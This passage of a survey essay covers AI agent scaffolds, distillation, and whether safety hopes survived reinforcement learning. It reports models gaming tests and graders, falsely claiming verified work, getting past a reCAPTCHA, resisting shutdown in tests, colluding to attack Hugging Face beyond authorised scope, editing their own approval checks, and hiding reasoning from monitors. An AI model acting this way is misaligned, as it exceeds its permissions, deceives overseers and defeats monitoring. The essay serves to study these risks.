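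Wang and Huang could not tell whether the scaffold's effect grows or shrinks with model size. The smallest model scored close to zero in some scaffolds and the largest got full marks on many tasks, which hid differences at both ends of the scale. One of the four models also came from a different family, so the models differed in more than size.

The maximum possible score similarly limited the gains in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), in which stronger models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 0.489 to 0.912, but models that already scored higher had less room to improve and more correct answers that a scaffold could spoil. The gain from a scaffold can therefore shrink simply because a test has become easy. It may also shrink because a better model does some of the scaffold's work itself. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational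 Separations* (2026) reports that larger models and longer chains of thought can narrow or close the gap between models with and without a scaffold.

### What separates the large effects from the small ones

Many of the large effects come from comparisons with a poor baseline. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the same model and scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. That gap shows how badly a scaffold can work, and an agent that can already run commands and see the results has avoided most of that loss. In METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4, improvements to a simple loop likewise added little.

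Small samples account for others. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one scaffold setting moved GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks by 26.7 points. But there were only 15 tasks, and repeating a run could change the score by 13.3 points, so none of the differences was statistically significant.

How much a scaffold adds also depends on the kind of task. A software repair usually involves a few files, and the agent can check whether it has succeeded by running the tests. Rebuilding a program or answering a research question requires the agent to decide how much to explore, so a scaffold that organizes the search can add more. The scaffold's effect can also depend on access to information. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed a bank's rules of conduct. Pooled over the models, five scaffolds scored between 87.3% and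 92.1%. But one model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a reviewer checked its work and only 82.1% when it had to search for the rules itself.

A scaffold's context management can help or hurt, depending on whether the model would otherwise run out of room. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a model that could see only a short stretch of text at a time solved 72 of 169 programming tasks with better context management, up from 43. But Hu and colleagues found that compressing the history lowered scores on ProgramBench by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it discarded details that the agent needed later. In Liu and Han's experiment, mini-SWE-agent never shortened its history, and 11 of its 45 attempts in one run ended because it ran out of room. The other scaffolds also failed most of those tasks, so the overflow had little effect on how it compared with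 them.

Separating accuracy from cost also removes some of the disagreement. Gundlach and colleagues count a scaffold's effect as large when an agent reaches the same accuracy for a hundredth of the price, as happened in their most extreme cases. Liu and Han would report the same result as no difference in accuracy and a large difference in cost. Accuracy is the more relevant measure for the claim that scaffolds would supply most of an agent's ability, although a much cheaper agent can also make more attempts on the same budget.

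The evidence for small effects has a weakness too, because much of it comes from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of those problems had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. Both faults make scaffolds look more alike than they are, because no scaffold can pass a test that rejects correct work, and a model that remembers the published fix can pass in any scaffold. But the faults can't explain the small average differences Arjmandi found on private tasks, or why Liu and Han could rule out a gap of more than 2 points on a separate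 spreadsheet-editing benchmark.

It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed to these results. Claude 4 Sonnet probably differs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both its pretraining and its later training, so the smaller benefit from OpenHands could come from either. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes the model's similar performance in eight scaffold configurations to the many kinds of tools and formats in its training data, but does not test a version trained without that variety. A clean experiment would run the same model, before and after reinforcement learning, in both a simple scaffold and an elaborate one, but none of these studies did this.

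Liu and Han switched off the extended reasoning of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the 45 hard tasks. Its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. That is what one would expect if reasoning learned in training partly substitutes for an elaborate scaffold. It may also help explain why Starace and Hu and colleagues, who also switched reasoning off, found larger scaffold effects than METR did. But 11 points is only five tasks, and Liu and Han calculate that a 45-task test would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time.

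## Which of the scaffold's jobs has the model taken over?

A benchmark score measures a model and a scaffold together, so it can't show which of them did a particular job. If a model learns to check its own work and the developer then removes the scaffold's reminder to do so, the score may not change. Finding out which one does each job requires reading the records of individual runs.

Auto-GPT is an awkward baseline because its model already wrote the plan, the criticism and the next command, although only under instructions in the prompt. A useful way to test whether a model has taken over a job is therefore to remove any prompt instruction or rule that requires the job and see if the model still does it.

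### Who starts each step

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four scaffolds, as well as GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The 6,204 scored runs covered three benchmarks of computer work. The researchers label each important step in a run by whether the model took it on its own, the model took it after a message from the scaffold, or the scaffold took it on the model's behalf.

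A close reading covered ten selected pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same hard command-line task in OpenHands and in PI, a very lean scaffold. The runs contained 192 points at which something had gone wrong and the agent could have acted on it. In 180 of them, or 94%, the model started the response itself. It usually diagnosed or patched the fault (133 cases), which fixed the problem 116 times. It switched to a different strategy 16 times, always successfully, and repeated the failed action only 11 times, 7 of them in a single run. By contrast, some agents on CORE-Bench in 2024 wasted their budgets reinstalling the same library, though the tasks were different.

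Ten pairs are a small sample, and Li and colleagues ran each task only once. They also excluded openJiuwen from this count and examined it separately. That scaffold routinely prompts the model to re-check its work, so the share of unprompted responses might be lower there.

The table compares Auto-GPT with the agents in this study.

| Job | Auto-GPT | Agents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the task | The model, because every prompt demanded a plan | The model; some scaffolds add a task list or helper agents |
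| Choosing the next step | The model, from twenty commands | The model, often by writing its own shell commands |
| Criticizing results | The model, because every prompt demanded criticism | The model, usually unprompted, but its final checks are unreliable |
| Calling tools | The model wrote the call and the code ran it | The same, with fewer formatting errors from most models |
| Remembering | The code, which retrieved old entries | The code resends the history, which usually fits in the context window |
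| Deciding when to stop | The model | The model, unless the scaffold ends the run or tells it to continue |

The scaffold PI has four tools, for reading, writing and editing files and for running shell commands, and none for planning. GPT-6 Astra completed 38 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 with PI, more than with any of the other four scaffolds that Li and colleagues tried with that model. Because a shell command can start any program on the machine, PI's four tools give the model more choices than Auto-GPT's twenty commands did.

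Most of what Auto-GPT's memory system did is no longer needed within a single run. The openJiuwen scaffold, running Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had to compress the history in only one of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks. In that task it reduced 1,450 messages to three, keeping the location of the output, the scores so far, the rejected options and a note on where to resume.

### Malformed calls and false reports

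Models differ in which of the scaffold's jobs they can do themselves. PI sets no time limit on shell commands, so a command that hangs can stall the run unless the model sets a limit. GPT-6 Astra set one on 56% to 67% of its shell calls in PI, but Kimi K3 often didn't. In a task that involved moving some text in an image, Kimi started an image editor without the instruction that closes it. Under PI, the run sat idle until the 40-minute deadline. When Kimi made the same mistake under openJiuwen, the scaffold returned a timeout message after 300 seconds. Kimi then worked out the cause itself, found that the editor had already saved the image, checked it pixel by pixel and passed, all within 11 minutes.

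OpenHands is less helpful when a model keeps making the same failing call, because it ends the run. It ended 55 runs this way, 48 of them because Kimi kept repeating an edit command without the text to insert. In one, Kimi had finished designing a repair to a payments program, but OpenHands stopped it after four bad calls, before it had written any code. Kimi passed the same task in PI and openJiuwen. A leading open model in 2026 could still fail because of badly formatted commands, as the demonstrations of 2023 often had.

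Models have been least successful at taking over criticism. Of Kimi's 45 failures on Terminal-Bench in openJiuwen, 35 ended with a final report, and in all 35 Kimi claimed to have verified every requirement. One task was to design a chip for a simple game console whose video output had to match a reference image exactly. Kimi fixed most of the errors. It then compared frame 40 of the chip's output with frame 60 of its own simulation, found no differences, and declared the output perfect. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

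openJiuwen had prompted Kimi to check its work again before finishing. Kimi spent seven more turns on this, using the same faulty comparison. The prompt appeared in 54 of the 63 tasks, but it decided the outcome in none of the matched pairs that Li and colleagues read. Auto-GPT's compulsory criticism field probably had the same weakness, since asking a model to criticize its work doesn't give it any new evidence. In another scaffold, Kimi fixed the chip's remaining defect and passed.

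A scaffold can also override a sensible decision to stop. One of GPT-6 Astra's tasks led to a reCAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep programs out. In three scaffolds, the model stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of those runs ended there and scored zero. The third scaffold, openJiuwen, automatically sends the model a message to continue whenever it stops without declaring the task complete. After two such messages, the model installed a speech-recognition program, transcribed the audio version of the test, got past it and earned full marks. Many operators would have preferred the model's first decision, which is why Li and colleagues warn against choosing training examples by score alone.

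### From the scaffold into the weights

A developer can train a model inside the scaffold it will use, so that it learns, for example, to write a better plan when the prompt asks for one. Gertler and colleagues point out that companies already train models with particular scaffolds, which blurs the boundary between model and scaffold. But the prompt is present throughout this training, so the model may not plan as well without it.

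Some evidence suggests that what a model learns this way depends on the scaffold it trained in. Li and colleagues cite Polar, a system that trains models through existing scaffolds. The same model gained 22.6 points from training in Codex but only 0.6 in Qwen Code, its own developer's scaffold, perhaps because it had already adapted to that one. *Harness-Zero*, a paper on moving a scaffold's benefits into a model, cites a coding experiment in which training with feedback from several scaffolds did not help the model in a plain ReAct loop it had not practised in.

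Distillation trains a model to reproduce what it did with a scaffold's help. Suppose a scaffold reminds the model to check whether a supplier's price is for a hundred boxes or a thousand. A developer records runs with the reminder, deletes the reminder from the records, and trains the model on them. If this works, the model will check the quantity without being reminded.

Paul Christiano called this step the obvious approach in his 2023 exchange, and traced it to a proposal he had made in 2016. After each round of distillation, the improved model could go back into the scaffold to work on something harder. He thought that plain imitation of the recorded work would be much more competitive than no distillation, but would hurt performance and introduce new errors. He guessed that the process-based rewards he favoured would cut the chance of being fatally uncompetitive by perhaps 30% compared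 with imitation.

Christiano saw building scaffolds and training models as stages of one process. He expected training on the outcomes of whole tasks to add little. A model that learns to do its scaffold's work through distillation fits his prediction, even if the finished agent has hardly any scaffold left.

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, tried something close to the imitation version. They developed a specialized scaffold for each of three kinds of work: editing spreadsheets, using simulated apps, and working out which chemicals would react to form a given product. Each scaffold had its own tools, rules and notes, which they had improved by studying failures on training tasks. They wanted to give a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, the benefit of these scaffolds while it ran in the much simpler mini-SWE-agent.

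The small model could not simply copy runs from the specialized scaffolds, because those runs used tools it would not have. Ye and colleagues therefore had a second model, the reviewer, read the scaffold's guidance and check each of the small model's replies before it took effect. The reviewer either approved the reply or replaced it with the smallest correction that followed the guidance, written as a command the small model could have issued. If the small model tried to finish too early, for example, the reviewer could substitute a program that checked the work. The record of each run left out the rejected replies and the reviewer's reasoning. Ye and colleagues then trained the small model to imitate these records and removed the reviewer and the specialized scaffold.

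On new tasks, training raised the model's average success rate from 23.3% to 44.3%. The untrained model scored 41.7% with the specialized scaffolds attached, so training preserved their full benefit. Training also reduced tokens per task by 27% to 86%, because the model no longer had to read the scaffold's instructions or make its extra calls. Ye and colleagues identified 28 habits that the scaffolds induced and the original model lacked, and the trained model reproduced 82.3% of them on average.

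The guidance seems to have mattered more than the extra examples. In a separate comparison, the model reached 30% after learning from guided reviews. It reached only 3% to 15% when it learned from a stronger model's own runs, from runs in the specialized scaffold, or from a reviewer that had no guidance or only the correct answer. These results all come from one small model that already did badly at the tasks, and a stronger model would have fewer habits left to learn.

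### What a model of the same size could not absorb

Distillation failed in the experiments in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, where the trained model was the same size as the one inside the scaffold. The largest experiment used Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics. Inside the scaffold, the model wrote 64 separate solutions, then combined them in groups of four until one remained, which took 85 calls ($64 + 16 + 4 + 1$). The model solved about 31% of the problems alone and 43.6% with the scaffold. Training it to write out the whole procedure in one pass raised its score to about 36% at best. A 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap, though it probably also started with more mathematical ability.

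The paper's theorem explains why such a gap might be unavoidable. It concerns whether any route leads from one junction to another on a map of one-way streets. Suppose a model can determine only whether a street runs directly from one given junction to another, which requires just a table lookup. A simple program can use the model to solve the problem. It keeps a list of the junctions it has reached, uses the model to find the streets leading out of them, and adds any new junctions until it finds the destination or has nowhere left to go. For a map with $N$ junctions, it needs at most $N^2$ queries, or a million for 1,000 junctions.

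A model that has to answer the whole question itself passes the map through the same number of layers whatever the map's size. The theorem also covers models that write a short chain of thought, which grows by only a fixed number of tokens when the input doubles in length. No such model can give the right answer for every map, however it is trained. The proof assumes a conjecture, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved, that fixed-depth computations can't solve every search problem of this kind. The short chain of thought doesn't help because there are few enough possible chains that a fixed-depth computation could check them all at once.

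A model may be able to take each step of a search and still lack the capacity to carry out the whole search. The theorem doesn't establish how well a model might do on typical maps or on maps of any one size. It also doesn't cover models that write long chains of thought, as reinforcement learning has trained models to do. In a test with 20-step arithmetic problems, a small model that wrote out only part of the working did much worse than the same model in a scaffold. Once it had learned to write out 19 or all 20 steps, it did as well alone as in the scaffold. A model can thus take over a scaffold's search by writing the search down, though this uses extra tokens.

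This also helps reconcile the two studies. The scaffolds in *Harness-Zero* mostly supplied know-how, such as when to check a result, and the trained model could still take many steps in a loop. The mathematics scaffold mostly supplied computation, and the trained model had to fit 85 calls' worth of work into one reply. Know-how seems much easier than computation to fit into the weights of a same-size model.

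### What stays outside the model

Gertler and colleagues divide a scaffold into eight components. The trained model has taken over much of the planning, some of the checking, and some of what they call operational knowledge, the standing instructions about how to do the work. The other components include the tool interface, the permissions, the sandbox (which limits the files, networks and programs the agent can reach) and the runtime (which handles retries and time limits).

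The scaffold still executes commands, as it did in 2023, and stores whatever must outlast the context window. The model could take over other jobs, but they would then no longer serve their purpose. For example, a model can learn to ask before it orders a thousand boxes, but a different prompt might overcome that tendency. A permission rule in code blocks the order whatever the model writes. Gertler and colleagues make the same distinction about written instructions, which influence a model without enforcing anything.

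They also keep permissions separate from the sandbox because either can fail alone. An agent confined to one folder can still delete everything in it, and requiring approval for each action doesn't protect against a program that has escaped its confinement.

Budgets work similarly. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, openJiuwen showed the model how much time it had left before every call on two of the benchmarks. The model could therefore plan around the deadline, but a clock outside the model still ended the run.

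A job can stay in the scaffold's code even when the model writes that code. Gertler and colleagues report that leading coding agents now write parts of their own scaffolds, and they describe how this could go wrong. An agent might edit a test to accept unfinished work, give a new tool permission to change files, and then turn off the approval rule for that tool. Each edit might look minor, but together they would leave the scaffold with little control over the agent.

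### OpenClaw's timer

Auto-GPT started work when a user typed in a goal, and most later agents also wait for a request. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, can start work by itself. The programmer Peter Steinberger launched it in November 2025. In February 2026, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's support (Fortune, 2026).

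A timer called the heartbeat keeps OpenClaw active. The project's January 2026 documentation, *Heartbeat (Gateway)*, gives the default interval as 30 minutes. At each interval, the software sends the model a fixed message where a user's message would go, with instructions to read a file called HEARTBEAT.md if it exists, "consider outstanding tasks", and check on its user now and then during the day.

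Suppose the box-buying firm writes in that file that it wants to know when a supplier changes its price. Every half hour, the model reads the note and can look up the price. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2025), an earlier version of the documentation, requires the model to answer with a fixed code, HEARTBEAT_OK, if nothing needs attention, and otherwise with only the text of the alert. In Li and colleagues' terms, the scaffold performs the first step by starting the run, and the model's decision about whether anything needs doing is prompted. If the model then opens the supplier's site, finds that the page has moved and searches for the new one, it starts those steps itself.

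The timer is very simple software. It works because post-training taught the model to respond helpfully to a user's message, so a program can set the model to work by sending one. The sample configuration in the 2025 documentation calls Claude Opus 4.5, a model that could already carry out long tasks in a plain loop. Nous Research uses the same method in its Hermes agent. The company's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a timer that sends an ordinary user message, but only when the agent is idle.

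OpenClaw therefore resembles what people imagined in the spring of 2023 more closely than most agents do, since ordinary software turns a model that waits for input into something that is active all day. But it is weak evidence that the software made the agent competent, because nobody seems to have published a comparison of OpenClaw running on a 2023 model and on a current one. Steinberger seems to have thought the model mattered a good deal. *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026) quotes a post in which he explained that he was joining OpenAI because he wanted to build an agent his mother could use, which would require "access to the very latest models and research". A model with shell access could schedule its own next run, but a clock outside the model would still have to start it.

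## Did the expected safety advantages survive reinforcement learning?

The 2023 case for scaffolded agents assumed that the model inside the scaffold had no aims that conflicted with the written goal, and that its plans passed through readable text. In December 2024, *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argued that neither assumption would hold once developers used reinforcement learning to make the model itself better at hard problems. According to the essay, a model that has only learned to imitate human writing is under little pressure to exceed human ability. It also has no reason to deceive strategically, because it only has to produce a plausible next token. A program could combine many calls to such a model, and each call would still be a simple prediction.

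Reinforcement learning rewards a finished answer as a whole. The essayist expected this to teach models to plan, and expected strategic behaviour to follow. The essayist also expected the chain of thought to become less trustworthy, since training rewards any text that leads to a correct answer, whether or not it describes how the model reached that answer.

Seth Herd agreed with most of this, but he saw almost no chance that humanity would stop at pure language models. He also thought the danger had not fully arrived, because OpenAI was rewarding o1 and o3 for correct answers to questions rather than for achieving things in the world. The essayist accepted the distinction but worried that training on real-world tasks would soon become common. Two months later OpenAI released deep research, which it had trained on browsing tasks.

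Another commenter defended reinforcement learning on safety grounds, using an example from modular arithmetic (finding remainders). A large model learns to give the answers at once, while a smaller model can't do this and learns through reinforcement learning to work them out in writing. If the two end up equally accurate, the small model is easier to oversee. It needs its written steps to solve the problems, so the steps probably show how it solves them, whereas the large model's method stays hidden in the network. The commenter conceded that adding reinforcement learning to any particular model makes that model riskier, and claimed only that a given level of ability is safer when it comes from written reasoning than from a stronger network.

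The essayist objected to comparing the models at equal ability, because the essayist thought the first priority should be to avoid a dangerous level of ability altogether. If systems built on plain language models turned out weaker, the essayist considered that an advantage. The commenter's argument also depended on developers using reinforcement learning instead of building stronger networks. The commenter believed that o1 and its successors were already discouraging OpenAI from developing GPT-5, but OpenAI released GPT-5 the following August.

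### Shortcuts nobody asked for

If an agent's only goals are the ones in its instructions, it should not take a shortcut that it knows its user would reject. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, set models to play chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat by normal play, on a computer where they could change the game's files. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), o1-preview, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 tampered with the game in a substantial fraction of trials without any hint that they should. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried it only after a hint that normal play would not succeed. This suggests that reasoning training made the difference, although the models differ in many other ways and an unwinnable chess game is a narrow test.

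*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by testing four open models before and after reinforcement learning, in up to eight settings where an unwanted action would earn a high score. For example, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale, and a customer-service agent can improve its ratings by sending the feedback link only to friendly customers. In the data-entry setting, one of several small tasks has an empty description file, and the information available to the model shows that the grading program checks only for an answer in the right format.

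Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the commercial models they also tested, found the empty file, read the grading program, and wrote a summary of an article that did not exist. A model that invented a third supplier to fill the file in a supplier comparison would be making the same kind of failure.

All four open models took such shortcuts more often after reinforcement learning. The relative increases ranged from 32% to 170%, so a model that had cheated 10% of the time would now cheat 13% to 27% of the time. On average, the rate rose by 43% in non-programming settings and by 301% in programming settings. The developers had trained all four models on mathematics and programming, so the larger increase came in an area the models had practised. Part of that increase reflects greater skill, because the earlier versions sometimes could not get far enough in a task to cheat.

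Written instructions still had a large effect. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told commercial models not to use the particular exploit, invalid sales fell almost to zero, though cheating on the programming problems fell much less. When they told the models to skip any data-entry task they could not do, made-up answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok, at 7%. In ordinary use, though, nobody can list every shortcut in advance. Cheating rates also varied widely between companies. Grok 4 cheated most and two Claude models least, so how much a model cheats seems to depend on the details of its training, not just on whether that training included reinforcement learning.

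### Self-preservation on paper

Cotra and others worried about worse failures than cheating on a task, such as an agent resisting shutdown or gathering resources because these help with almost any goal. In 2025, He and colleagues built a test of whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue such instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, deception, and pretending to share people's aims.

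Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave this test to OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released versions from many points in training. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each response showed the behaviour. The table shows the share of responses that did at five of the sixteen points tested.

| Stage of training | Instrumental responses |
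|---|---|
| After imitating worked examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

The rate of instrumental responses peaked early in reinforcement learning, but most of the rise happened before that stage began. By the end of reinforcement learning, the rate was less than half what it had been after imitation training. Thirteen tasks that had drawn an instrumental response no longer did, and three that had not drawn one now did. If training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

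The peak is less certain than the final drop. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final responses but on only 55% of those from step 200. Alparslan and colleagues may also have exaggerated the drop by limiting each response to 1,024 tokens. Reinforcement learning often makes a model reason at greater length, so the later versions may have reached the limit before describing a plan.

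Both studies tested a larger model from the same family, OLMo-3-32B-Think. Between the end of imitation and the end of reinforcement learning, its instrumental responses fell from 35.5% to 22.4%, while its rate of cheating in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings rose by 32%. Reinforcement learning seems to have made this model more willing to cheat for a score but less inclined to write about deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The fall in instrumental responses may be partly because a program that checks mathematics answers doesn't reward self-preservation. Training on longer and more varied tasks might reward it, but neither study tested that.

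### A time horizon of 11 hours, or 270

Cheating has become common enough to interfere with measurements of what models can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task that it completes half the time. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating, and it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

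| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it isn't a fair compromise. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

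It also thinks that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate doesn't reflect only the model's character. GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't refute Paul Christiano's hope that useful agents would arrive before serious reward hacking, because his hope concerned agents that nobody had optimized end to end. But by then OpenAI had chosen to build agents by optimizing them end to end.

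### The attack on Hugging Face

The following month, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. The agents were told that they would fail if they used any other route. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified route is impossible in 30% to 40% of the tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

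For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records over six days at OpenAI's offices. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, the agents had found a shortcut that would have earned them full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how each agent had reached its answer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check, yet the agents spent days trying to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about the scorer there.

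Wijk and colleagues analyzed the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 cited shared infrastructure or passwords, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The main motive was learning about the scorer for around 60% and finding solutions or earlier attempts for roughly 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the reasons, and the researchers did not have time to check its work in detail, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

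The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorized only the target server, and another acknowledged this but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent did refuse to join, another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it would be social engineering. But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, and no agent alerted a human.

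In a separate summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents were trying to mislead the automated scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

### Learned aims, literal reading or imitation

An agent told to pass a test might pursue the written task literally, without any learned aim, and treat every route to a pass as acceptable unless someone forbids it. This explanation fits the sales assistants, most of which stopped logging invalid sales when told not to, but not the agents in ExploitGym. Their instructions stated the permitted route, and they discussed that rule at length while looking for ways around it. An agent that followed the instructions literally would have reported that its task was impossible.

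Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at different levels of reasoning effort. All six cheated more often at high effort than at low, although in three cases the difference was within the margin of error. Carelessness is therefore not a good explanation either, since more reasoning should reduce cheating that comes from not thinking about what the user wanted.

Training on outcomes, on the other hand, gives a model a direct incentive to attend to how it is scored. When no honest attempt can succeed at a task, only a cheat can earn the reward. If a single attempt in a group finds a cheat, the update strongly favours everything in that attempt. A model that practised on many such tasks could learn to treat a passing score as the goal of any task that looks like a test. Some direct evidence comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a habit of writing code that handles only the test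 cases. Anthropic attributes this partly to reinforcement learning that had rewarded it, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out.

They could not tell how much of the cheating came from exploits learned in training and how much from a general style of reasoning. The cause of the Hugging Face attack is also unknown, because the investigation's agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs, which it says could take weeks or months.

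The models may also be imitating characters in their training text, which includes many stories about hackers and conspiring machines. The simulator framing emphasizes this kind of imitation. OLMo-3-7B-Think gave instrumental responses to a quarter of the tasks before any reinforcement learning, so it didn't need that training to write as such a character. Some messages on the agents' board also read like fiction, with appeals to "the collective" and calls for volunteers to sacrifice themselves.

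Imitation may explain how the attack spread better than how it began. An agent that opened the board filled its context with messages from agents already taking part, and a model trained to predict text tends to continue the pattern in its context. Over 90% of the agents active on the board at the time quickly joined the attack. OpenAI had also trained its agents to work with other agents in some situations, which could also have led them to join. But imitation alone doesn't explain why cheating rose after reinforcement learning in all four open models.

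The most plausible account combines these causes. Training on outcomes probably taught the models to seek a passing score by any means, the impossible tasks brought out that tendency, and the message board spread the results. This account explains less well why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Other agents had often recruited them or urged them on, and they may have mistaken these requests for instructions. Several believed they were already disqualified and had little to lose, but others gave up a real chance of success.

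The agents were mostly trying to pass a test that people had set them, whereas Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had imagined GPT-10 secretly pursuing its own ends while planning a party. The agents' instructions combined a goal, capturing the target, with a limit on how to achieve it, and they pursued the goal without observing the limit. The goal claim therefore fails where it mattered most for safety, because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had relied on people being able to write constraints into the goal in plain English.

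### Readable reasoning

The legibility claim can fail because a chain of thought is unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the model reached its answer, as when GPT-3.5 followed a hint without mentioning it. It can also fail because the chain of thought is accurate but leaves out what an overseer needs to know. Researchers call the extent to which the written reasoning reveals misbehaviour "monitorability".

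A commenter on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* doubted that the reasoning takes place in the text, and saw the text as a projection of a process inside the network that is still hidden. The commenter who had defended reinforcement learning agreed that nobody should assume the text is faithful to that process, but thought faithfulness was a much easier problem than interpreting a network of 100 billion parameters. For example, researchers can reword the reasoning to remove any code hidden in the wording, or insert an error and see whether the answer changes.

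Developers can also destroy their ability to monitor a model's reasoning by using that reasoning in training. If they penalize the model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may stop mentioning it but continue to cheat. OpenAI researchers warned about this in a 2025 paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Another paper that year, co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called monitoring the chain of thought valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo reports.

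METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives a reason not to train against a model's chain of thought. The model cheated and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, but it did so fairly openly, and OpenAI had avoided training against its chain of thought. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches minor misconduct would probably also catch systematic power-seeking. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

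OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its flagship GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September, reports that the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It is also less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the flags depend partly on the chain of thought, these two results are hard to separate, because a model that reveals less would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

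OpenAI stresses that its most worrying findings, that Astra could sometimes avoid detection, come largely from tests where researchers told it to. It also found no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text. But the decline also appears in the company's standard evaluations, according to the system card as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack quotes the card's phrase "a substantial decrease".

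Early in 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, which it considered good news for monitoring. By September, a measure of that control had risen from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra, according to Forkast. A model with this control can also leave things out of its written reasoning, though Forkast describes the change as an improvement.

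Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that can pass text through the same layers several times before producing each token. Such a model can do more of its thinking without writing it down. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra's reasoning than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

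The design seems to support Oliver Habryka's forecast that written reasoning would become a less faithful guide as models improved, although he expected models to do more of their work internally anyway and did not predict a particular design. It also counts against the commenter's hope that reinforcement learning would let developers keep the network itself weak and put the reasoning in the text.

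### What investigators still get from it

Written reasoning is still one of the best sources of evidence about what agents are trying to do. Most of what Wijk and colleagues learned about motives came from about 1,300 records with the agents' raw chains of thought. Without that reasoning, an attack on a company that stores datasets would have looked like an attempt to steal answers. The reasoning showed that most of the agents cared more about the scorer than the answers, and that many knew they were exceeding their instructions.

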